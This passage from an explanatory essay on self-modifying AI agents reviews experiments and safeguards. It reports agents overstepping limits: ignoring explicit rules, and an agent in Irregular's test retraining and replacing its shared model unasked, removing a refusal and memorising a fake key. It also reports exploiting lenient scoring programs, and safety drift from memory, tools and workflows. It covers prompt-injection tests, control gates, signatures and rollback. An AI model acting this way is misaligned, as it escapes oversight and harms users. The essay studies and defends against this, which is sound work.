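*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay, describes a mid-2026 experiment with a harder kind of work. Researchers took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model access to answer them. The people who wrote the original papers rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. An agent this poor at research is unlikely to redesign its own learning procedure. But two papers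 are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since, so a company shouldn't treat this result as a limit on the agent it runs now.

The same experiment also suggests that instructions are an unreliable limit. The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to request a review and how long the paper could be. These weren't safety rules, and there is no sign that the agents meant harm. But an agent that can overlook a page limit may also overlook a system prompt instruction such as "do not modify your own harness".

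A model may keep behaving well as it becomes more capable, and may follow instructions more reliably. But an assessor can't tell from the logs whether a model behaves well or just hasn't yet had a reason to behave badly. OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on restricting what the model can reach. A customer knows less about the model than OpenAI does, and has at least as much reason to be cautious.

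### Irregular's retraining experiment

Sometimes there is no limit because nobody expected to need one. In September 2026 the AI security lab Irregular described an agent that retrained and replaced its own model during an ordinary repair job. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, one self-hosted open-weight model had two roles. One instance ran a coding agent, and another ran the application the agent had to maintain. Both loaded their weights from the same stored version. The model was from Alibaba's Qwen series, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*.

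The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language that Irregular invented. For example, a request to add a column showing the rating minus 1.09 should have produced a one-line kelp command. The application scored 0% on held-out queries at the start, which gave the researchers a clean baseline.

They told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries, and added, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." They didn't tell it to train anything, change any weights or deploy a new model. The agent had the application's code, local tests, training tools, the weights and a way to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it and installed the result. The application and all future instances of the coding agent then ran on weights the agent had produced. The agent could instead have tried to repair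 the surrounding software, perhaps by adding a description of kelp to the application's prompt.

This meets the three conditions for self-modification because reported errors directed the change, the change lasted, and nobody approved the steps. Irregular's definition of "agentic self-modification" is narrower in one respect. It covers only changes to the deployed model that nobody explicitly asked for, so an agent that rewrote its harness wouldn't count.

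#### What made retraining more likely

Whether an agent proposed fine-tuning depended strongly on its capabilities and on what it found in its environment. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely when Irregular provided a clear way to fix the problem in the application. Capable models sometimes proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code repository suggested it.

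Proposing a new model is much easier than installing one that works. To install one, the agent has to assemble suitable examples, run the training without errors, and get the server to load the result. Irregular describes completing the whole update as "less reliable" than proposing it, but gives no success rate. So the experiment shows that an agent can do this unprompted, but not how often a company should expect it. The agent failed most often at completing the update, which depends on skill that is likely to improve.

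#### What changed besides the query answers

Besides writing kelp, the retrained model could reproduce some of the made-up private details that Irregular had planted in the material available for training, without access to the source. TechRadar reports that it reproduced three of six planted items, including a fake access key. In a separate test, retraining removed the model's learned refusal to answer questions about fictional competitors. Nothing dangerous was at stake, but the agent had removed a restriction while making the application more helpful.

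Both changes reached every service that used the shared model. Suppose the shipping company ran its booking agent and its customer chatbot on the same weights. The chatbot could then reveal a customer's address from an old bug report, even though it had never had access to the reports. Deleting the reports wouldn't remove the address from the weights.

#### How close this is to real use

Companies do host open models themselves for cost, data security and control, and using one capable model for several jobs is a natural way to save money. The instruction was also realistic, because people usually tell a coding agent what result they want and let it choose the method.

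Other features made retraining unusually attractive. The model couldn't have known an invented language, so the application failed completely. Real applications more often fail on a few difficult cases. The agent also had everything it needed for retraining, including permission to install the new model. In a large company, separate teams would normally control some of these things. A customer that rents its model through an API would have no weights to replace. The closest real match is probably a small team that runs everything on one server under one account.

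The experiment is directly relevant to such a team, and the remedy takes fairly little effort. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether a task's scope includes changing the model and on how the company evaluates and approves the resulting model. Training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering work, but an agent with permission for both can still combine them into a change that nobody authorised.

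### Enforced limits in a research system

*Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent whose limits are mostly external. The agent can rewrite the part of the system called the genome, which holds prompts, tools, skills, stored lessons and the procedure for proposing changes. The scoring programs, hidden test data, budget and rules for accepting a change are in a separate part, the kernel, which the agent has no write access to. The kernel also records the agent's tool calls, so the record of what the agent ran doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

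An agent may propose one edit to the genome at a time. The kernel checks that the edit touches at most 12 files, all within the genome, and then compares the old and new versions on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. It rejects the edit if either score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.03, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, presumably because such a large jump may well come from a faulty test. A separate spending cap, normally $4, can stop an individual problem-solving run before any call to the model.

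These limits have had little use so far. The system tried once to pass a self-written set of lessons through the gate, and the kernel rejected it on cost. This suggests that the cost limit works, but the other checks have not yet been tested on a long series of changes.

A series of edits could cause trouble because the cost limit is relative to the current version. If the kernel accepts five edits that each raise the cost by half, the agent ends up costing $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$ times as much as the original, although every edit was within the limit. Similarly, five losses of 0.03 add up to 0.15. Comparing every new version with the original as well as its predecessor would prevent this drift. A fixed ceiling on cost would also help.

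The hidden tests could also be flawed themselves. Agents working on research problems exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round, even though they couldn't edit those programs. In another run, an agent wrote the scoring program and got the direction of the score wrong, and none of the automatic checks detected the error. Protecting a test from the agent therefore helps little if the test is flawed.

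The spending cap is also a weaker limit than it sounds. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports spending about $180 on model costs for work on fourteen problems, which produced four results beyond the published record in quantum information. One of those results cost $1.31. A cap protects well against a loop that runs all weekend, but a capable model may need only a few dollars to make a change that matters.

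### Approval of the training and of the release

If people must approve a change, the assessor should find out exactly what they approve. The booking agent needs at least two approvals. The first is for training or editing a model at all, and it depends on the data the agent would use and on who else uses that model. The second is for putting the finished version into service. It depends on test results that don't exist when the training begins, so the first approval shouldn't count as the second.

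*Weight Coding* (2026) shows how this can work in a commercial product. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 edits the weights of a recommender, the model that decides which items users see. This isn't self-modification, since the agent edits a different model, but the approval problem is the same. The agent tries edits on one day of data, retests those with large effects on other days, and discards any whose effect reverses direction. Engineers choose which validated edits to test on real users, then use the results to decide what to release.

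The agent evaluated more than 2,000 versions of its edits. If an engineer spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them all would take more than eight working weeks, so the engineers have to rely on a filter. The agent built this filter, which is software that tests its edits, and checked it against the company's own evaluator before the first search. An assessor would want a person to repeat that comparison occasionally, because a mistake in the filter could reject good candidates or pass bad ones to the engineers. The tests on real users provide a check that the agent didn't build.

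The agent in *Weight Coding* also installs the edited model once an engineer has approved it. This can be safe, but it matters whether the agent waits because it has been instructed to or because the deployment system rejects unapproved files.

A company can enforce the wait with a digital signature. Software calculates a short fingerprint of the weights file, and the fingerprint changes if any weight changes. The reviewer examines the test results for that file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key kept on another machine. The model server loads only files with a valid signature, so if the agent alters the file after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the file won't load. The same method works for harness code and skills. Signing every note in the agent's memory would be tiresome, so a company might require signatures only for notes that load in every session.

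None of this helps if the reviewer can't judge the change. Nobody can judge new weights by reading them, so whoever approves a weight change is relying on the tests. The reviewer therefore needs test results for the exact file under review, and enough time and authority to reject it.

### What AI developers have committed to

The companies that make the most advanced models have also published their own limits, some about how a model should behave and others about what the company will do as its models get better at AI research.

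*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude should not influence the training, values or instructions of any AI model, including itself, in ways its principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked. Principals are those whose instructions Claude acts on, namely Anthropic and its customers and users. When Claude helps develop a model, it should follow the intentions of the people it works for, and should not steer the model toward Claude's own views or try to preserve Claude's own traits.

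The phrase "would forbid if asked" matters in a case like Irregular's, where nobody had mentioned training. An agent following the rule would have to consider whether the owner of a shared model would object to the model being replaced. But the agent might decide, sincerely and wrongly, that the owner wouldn't mind. The rule limits behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't present it as sufficient. The company says it gives safety priority over Claude's other values because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail.

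OpenAI's commitments concern capabilities. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* treats AI self-improvement as one of three areas in which the company tracks the risk of severe harm, because self-improvement could make AI systems harder for people to control. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months.

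According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), systems at the High level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and systems at the Critical level also need them during development. For self-improvement, the main safeguard at the High level is security against theft of the model's weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the same month, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The framework provisionally called for halting further development until it had.

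That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, one of the other tracked areas. OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. By November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has also said fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

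The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two capability levels for AI research. A model reaches one if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. At these levels, the framework calls for tighter security and a review of the safety argument, including before large-scale internal use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also covers such capabilities. Since a February 2026 revision, it has relied more on published risk reports and less on fixed triggers.

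These frameworks all mainly address models that accelerate research inside AI companies. They set no limit on a customer's coding agent that rewrites its own harness, and a model far below every threshold can still replace the weights of the application it maintains. The customer has to set and enforce most of the limits on a deployed agent. The developers' frameworks are instead relevant to how much more capable the next model behind the agent might be.

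### European rules on changes after release

The law may also require approval for products that can affect people's health or rights. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. For some products, an independent body must take part.

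A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system still meets the requirements. An unplanned change that has no such effect doesn't qualify, but the provider needs some evidence of that.

Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which the system learns from its own biased outputs. For example, a recruitment system that learns only from the people it recommended can't correct its mistakes about the others.

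Under the Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties for the modified version. The Act makes no exception for changes the software makes on its own, so a customer that lets an agent rewrite such a system could take on those duties without writing any code.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company should check the current date for its type of product.

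#### The threshold for modified general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the one behind the booking agent. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ calculations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

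A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per weight for each token of text:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. Suppose a model with 27 billion weights learned from 20 trillion tokens. Its training took about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, and the threshold is about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$. If the shipping company fine-tunes the model on 10,000 bug fixes of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$, or one two-millionth of the original amount.

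So an ordinary customer is very unlikely to reach the threshold, and an agent that edits weights directly may use almost no training compute. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but it is a poor guide to risk because even a tiny edit can disable a model. Irregular's agent removed a refusal during a routine repair.

### American plans for changes to medical devices

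In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for medical devices. Normally, a device's maker needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that could improve every month. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan.

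In guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks for three things in a plan. The maker describes the specific modifications it intends to make. For each one, it sets out a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. It then assesses the benefits and risks, including how the modifications might affect each other. A plan can cover updates that software installs automatically and updates that differ between hospitals.

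Under the guidance, makers should keep the list of modifications limited and specific enough to test. An entry such as "The software will improve itself as needed" would not be acceptable. The modified device must also stay within its intended use. A maker that departs from the plan may have to apply for a new authorisation.

### One self-updating product under both systems

Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list. Each month the software selects scans for which doctors have since confirmed the diagnosis, retrains itself on them and installs the new version if it passes a fixed set of tests. It is a medical device in both jurisdictions, and in the EU it would be a high-risk system because an independent body must assess it.

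The company's plan might require the new version to detect at least 90% of collapsed lungs, allowing for two standard errors, on 300 confirmed cases that never enter the training data. If the January version finds 279 of them, or 93%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{300}} \approx 0.015$$

and the lower end of the range is just above 90%, so it passes this test. If the February version finds 275, the lower end is about 88.5% and the January version stays in use. The 90% floor is fixed, so a series of small losses can't slip through. The plan would also need a limit on false alarms and separate results for different groups of patients and types of scanner, since a good average can hide a failure on portable machines. Reusing the same 300 cases every month would gradually weaken the test.

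| Change | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| The planned monthly retraining passes every test | No new assessment | No new application |
| The company releases a version that failed a test | The exemption for planned changes doesn't apply | The plan doesn't cover it |
| The software starts flagging broken ribs as well | New purpose, so a new assessment | New application |
| The software lowers its own pass mark | Unplanned; a new assessment if compliance is affected | Departs from the plan, so a new application is likely |
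| A hospital retrains its copy without the company | The hospital may become the provider | The company's plan doesn't cover it |

The results are similar, but the company has to do different work to get them. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale and has published detailed advice on what the plan should contain. The AI Act contains less guidance on writing such a plan, and the company would also have to satisfy Europe's separate rules for medical devices, under which the independent body may need to approve significant changes. A plan written for the FDA would be a sensible starting point for the European documentation, but the company couldn't assume that the European body would accept it.

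Under both systems, what matters is whether the company described the change beforehand and can show that the result is still within the approved limits, not whether a person or the software chose it. This suits a product that adjusts its weights within a known range, but it suits an open-ended agent poorly, because nobody can list in advance the changes the agent will propose. To put such an agent in a medical device, a company would have to restrict it to changes that the plan describes, or hold back each new change until the company had checked whether that change needed fresh approval.

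## Checking for side effects and whether the change can be undone

Whoever approves a change usually sees test results for the task it is meant to improve. Those results won't show whether the change also made the agent worse at other work or less likely to refuse harmful requests. An assessor has to look for side effects separately and find out whether restoring an earlier version would remove them.

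### How a change spreads to other tasks

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training that improves one skill can alter any other. SEAL gradually forgot old passages as it learned new ones, and the retraining in Irregular's experiment removed a refusal unrelated to the query language.

Stored text affects only the sessions that load it, and its effects can be very narrow. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes on what they learned. Almost all found that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra building blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same. Removing one lesson from a model's weights usually affects other behavior too.

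A note with general wording applies much more broadly. For example, "Finish the job without asking" applies to every request the booking agent receives, regardless of why the agent wrote the note.

A model that rewrites its stored text can also lose earlier skills. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports that when models rewrote skill files for 30 rounds without feedback, the files drifted toward what the model would have written unaided. The content that a model wouldn't have written was the most useful. Deleting it from the original files lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score by 8.0 points more than deleting the same amount of other content, and GPT-6.1-Sol's by 2.3 points more. In the booking agent's files, repeated rewriting could remove a line about one port's odd customs form but would keep general advice about testing.

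Tools cause trouble when the agent reuses them in a setting they don't suit. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. The tool worked as before, but the new data needed more protection. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, similarly concludes that any stored experience can be harmless at first and become unsafe when the agent applies it more widely or gives it more authority.

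### Four routes to harmful drift

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-modification that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They looked for it in systems that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow (the arrangement of steps and model calls that produces an answer).

| Route | What changed | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A small coding model trained on tasks it invented | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
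| Model | A computer-use agent trained on tasks chosen to suit its ability | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies from past attempts | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | A search program rearranged a coding system's steps | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Tools | Agents wrote tools and reused them on riskier tasks | Unsafe outcomes | None given | 65.5% |

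The coding model in the first row was trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems, solves them, and learns from a program that checks the answers. On 160 requests for malicious code, its refusals fell from 50 to one. Three related models also became less safe on every test the researchers gave them. When the researchers repeated the training and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

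These small research models refused fewer than a third of the malware requests even before the change, so they are a poor guide to a well-protected commercial model. The memory result deserves more weight because that agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model that initially refused nearly all the malware requests. The agent then worked on 50 ordinary software bugs for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its context, it refused barely half the malware requests, although its weights were unchanged and none of the bugs involved malware.

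The workflow result shows that a harmful change can look harmless. A search for better coding scores produced a workflow that makes three independent attempts and picks the best. The picking step tended to select the most complete answer, which for a malware request is the most dangerous one. Reviewers who read the new workflow would probably have approved it.

The tool experiment is weaker evidence of drift. In each of its 25 cases, the agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and then a similar job where the obvious code is unsafe, such as unpacking an archive built to write files outside that folder. Shao and colleagues don't compare this with agents that wrote fresh code for the second job, whose code might have been just as unsafe. In a separate test, models were asked to turn public software containing hidden malicious code into tools, and the best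 model refused only 7.3% of the time.

### Habits learned from past success

An agent that remembers which actions earned good ratings may repeat them where they do harm. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance and breathing exercises had worked well before, and the agent recommended them to a user who had been shot. Leading models of the time followed the rewarded pattern against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the histories.

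This kind of habit can appear suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This was one simulation with ten test requests, so the timing means little, but a safety check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

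Simple fixes helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A little extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64%.

### Later evidence on harmless experience

One objection to the memory result is that any long addition to the context might distract a model from its safety training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Agents collected experience from harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful ones. All seven models did worse on all three safety tests. On a test of harmful browser tasks, for example, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

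In a second set of runs, the agents kept adding notes on their experience as they worked, and GPT-4o reached 51% on the browser test. When the researchers replaced the notes with more detailed instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, almost the same as at the start. The content of the notes therefore caused most of the decline in safety. Notes from successful work describe how to get things done and rarely mention when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made GPT-4o less safe, and safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

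The model seemed safer before the change partly because it failed at some harmful tasks. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses occurred mainly because the model had learned from the notes to format its output correctly, which let it complete harmful tasks it would previously have botched. An assessor who sees refusals fall should check whether the model had actually been refusing or had tried and failed.

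Zhao and colleagues also tried storing examples of refusals. This largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent then refused harmless requests more often, which a safety score alone would not have shown.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) also supports the link with memory. It removed a memory built to resemble the product of earlier drift, and attacks then succeeded much less often.

### Opposite results in one report

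*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (version 1.5; Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reports both harmful drift and a case where self-modification seems to have left safety intact. The report comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and shares several authors with *Your Agent May Misevolve*.

It repeats the 40-case memory test on 11 newer models. Averaging its results over the models gives these rates of unsafe responses:

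| Domain | Without memory | With memory of past successes | With memory and a warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an important exception to the averages. It gave no unsafe responses in any domain, with or without memory, so this kind of drift isn't inevitable. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in customer service rose from 0% to 100%, and the warning made no difference. In sales, much of the unsafe behaviour occurred without memory, so only the increase with memory counts as drift.

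Liu and colleagues also repeated the tool tests. After agents began storing tools, between 24% and 56% of the riskier second tasks ended unsafely, depending on the model. The reported rate before self-modification was zero, but the measure counts only cases in which the agent reuses a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools would score zero however careless its code was. Models adopted public software with hidden malicious code 82% to 95% of the time. A safety reminder cut this to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but hardly helped Kimi K2, which still adopted such software 87% of the time.

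The contrary result comes from OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents running on four models read and posted there for 48 hours and could rewrite their SOUL file, which holds an agent's core instructions about its character and conduct. The researchers then ran 30 attacks, using web pages with hidden instructions and fake versions of trusted sites, to test whether the agents would give up secrets or take unauthorised actions.

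| Model | Successful attacks with the initial file | With the self-modified file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-modification preserved safety and may have improved it. The evidence for an improvement is weak, because even the largest drop, from 16 to 10, is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of tests are independent. But a collapse like the one in customer service would have been obvious.

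#### What could explain the contrast

The agents learned from very different material. In the memory tests, the stored histories rewarded shortcuts. On Moltbook, 38 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety or attacks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to human interference with the forum. An agent that reads warnings about hidden instructions for two days may well write "don't trust unverified requests" in its SOUL file, which is the advice it needs to pass an injection test.

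The tests also covered different failures. An agent can resist a fake banking page and still give refunds to everyone who complains, because nothing in the refund request looks like an attack. The Moltbook agents didn't face the refund cases, so they might have failed those too.

The third difference is what changed and who changed it. All four models in the Moltbook test used the same SOUL file, which the MiniMax agent had rewritten, so the other three were tested on instructions they hadn't written. OpenClaw agents also saved what they learned elsewhere, such as in logs, skills and Python code. The test covered only the SOUL file, so it would have missed any harmful lesson stored in those other places.

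The learning material seems the most likely explanation, but the experiments didn't vary it on its own. To help separate the causes, researchers could run the same agents on a forum without the safety posts, then give them both the injection tests and the refund cases. For now, the Moltbook result is good evidence that self-modification doesn't always weaken safety, but it gives a company little reason to assume its own agent will be safe.

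### What rollback restores

Rollback means replacing the changed parts of a system with saved copies. A saved weights file restores the old model exactly, but restoring it also discards everything useful the model learned after the file was saved. With text, someone can usually delete one bad line and keep the rest. Lin and colleagues describe changes to text as reversible and changes to weights as impossible to roll back precisely, though restoring a saved weights file is an exception.

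*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends version control for skills, so that each addition, edit or deletion has a date and shows whether a person or the agent made it. This makes it easy to restore a file, but choosing the right version takes more care. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an agent that checks its permission before every protected action, and an optimised version that keeps acting where the original would have stopped. If a safety test finds this fault in the next proposed edit, rejecting the edit leaves the current version in place, which may have the same fault. The company needs to go back to the last version that passed the test.

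Deleting the original source of a problem may not be enough either, because agents copy and summarise what they store. In an experiment from *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record had no effect because the information survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. A method that recomputed only the text that depended on the record removed the information as completely as a full reset, while recomputing 133 tokens instead of 1,235. Skills can survive in the same way. *OBLIVION* (2026) examines whether an agent can rebuild a withdrawn skill from leftover helper programs, memory entries and records of earlier tasks. Deleting the booking agent's note "skip the permissions check", for example, would leave in place any script the agent had written because of it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) therefore withdraws and repairs everything derived from a deleted item.

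Restoring an agent from a backup doesn't reverse what it did to the outside world. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, says "Rollback cannot undo damage". Restoring a booking agent won't undo an email it sent, a refund it issued or its disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. If the agent wrote a bad lesson in the company's shared handbook before it was restored, it may read the lesson there and learn it again. The survey by Chen and colleagues found much more research on blocking unsafe material than on repairing what agents have derived from it, or on testing whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

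### The Layered Mutability experiment

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) offers a framework for thinking about partial rollback and a small experiment that demonstrates the problem. The framework divides an agent into five layers: what the model learned in pre-training, its later safety and behaviour training, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights after release. People can easily read and restore a self-description. They can also read memory, but can't easily tell how much each entry matters. Changes to weights are the hardest to inspect.

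Tallam combines these differences in a score for how hard a layer is to oversee:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o+0.05}$$

where $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ is how strongly it affects behaviour, $r$ is how reversible it is and $o$ is how easily people can observe it, all on a scale from 0 to 1. With Tallam's example values for memory, this gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65 / 0.60 ≈ 0.61. Self-description scores 0.02 and weight changes score 0.90. Tallam chose the values as illustrations, so the ranking reflects judgement and not measurement.

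The experiment tested whether restoring an agent's self-description also restores its behaviour. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, had an original description that called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. An edited version called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited version was active, the agent received five messages from users who wanted speed and confidence, and it could save what it learned to memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five workplace dilemmas, such as whether to release a barely tested fix.

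| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style (1–7) | Readiness to act (1–7) | Thoroughness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Edited | Saved from the five messages | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Original, restored | Same memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The decisive style had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, a shift of 5.0 points. After the restoration it was still 3.4 points above the start, so the share that remained was

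$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0} = \frac{3.4}{5.0} = 0.68$$

An administrator who compared the description with its backup would have found a perfect match, even though the agent still behaved much more like the edited version than the original.

The figure of 0.68 shouldn't be taken as a general rate. With five tasks, changing one answer's score by one point would move the figure by 0.04. The same calculation gives 0.65 for readiness to act and 0.94 for thoroughness. The decisive-style score had also reached the top of its scale, which could hide a larger shift. The test used one small model, one judge and one set of messages, so it can't show how other agents would behave.

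The experiment also lacks a comparison that would identify the cause. One of the messages asked the agent to remember that the team valued speed over completeness. An agent that had the original description throughout and received the same messages might also have scored 5.4. In that case, it would have been following its users' stated wishes, and the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect of its own. Either way, restoring one layer does not restore the agent if another layer still contains what the agent learned. Here, clearing the memory as well would have recreated the starting conditions, because the weights never changed.

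### Retesting a changed system

The following sequence suits the booking agent after six months of notes, scripts and harness edits. It assumes the company saved each layer when it first tested the agent.

1. Pause self-modification and copy the current state, including the memory, skills, harness, system prompt and model identifier. Otherwise the agent may change again during the tests, and the evidence of what went wrong may disappear.

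2. Rerun the original safety tests with the current memory and tools loaded. Testing the bare model would miss most of the drift described above. The tests should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to catch an agent that has started refusing too much. Small samples give little assurance. If an agent fails none of 30 tests, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

3. Test skills that the change should not have affected, with a few tasks of each kind the agent handles. Add some cases in which the usually successful action is wrong, such as a complaint that doesn't deserve a refund. If the product scans new skills for malicious content, check that the scanner covers skills the agent writes itself. Lin and colleagues found that Hermes's scanner blocked only one of 40 malicious payloads that came through its self-modification route.

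4. Restore one layer at a time and repeat the tests that got worse. If the old memory brings the refusals back, the fault is probably in the notes. If no single layer does, two may be acting together, so restore combinations and finally everything. An agent that still behaves differently after a full restoration has changed somewhere the backup doesn't cover, or is running on a model that the provider has replaced.

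5. Correct the fault in a test copy, let the copy resume learning, and test it again. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying system must remain correctable as well as pass today's tests. They propose giving it a fixed set of corrections and measuring whether it applies them to new cases. Their own experiment is only a toy. Accuracy barely changed as training continued, while the benefit of a correction fell by about 12%, a difference much smaller than the variation in the results. But the check is cheap. A programmer could tell the booking agent that a certain customer needs written confirmation and see whether it applies the rule the following week.

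6. List what the agent did outside its own files while the fault was present, such as payments, messages and entries in shared documents. People will have to deal with these separately.

The last decision is how often to repeat the tests. Tallam recommends setting the review interval by the deepest layer that can change. If the booking agent can edit only its self-description and memory, the company should set the interval by how quickly the memory changes, which could mean a short set of tests every night. If the agent also fine-tunes its model each Sunday on the week's work, someone should check that week's notes before training starts and test the new weights before the agent uses them. A monthly review would come after four rounds of training, and by then deleting a bad note would no longer remove what the model had learned from it.

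## Judging public claims about AI that changes itself

The shipping company can retest its own agent whenever it likes, but it learns about other people's systems mainly from headlines, advertisements and company reports. These may influence which agent it buys next and what it lets that agent do. Many of the claims are partly true. The usual problem is that short claims leave out which system changed, who chose the change or how anyone measured the gain, and readers fill the gaps with what they already believe about AI.

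### Restating a headline

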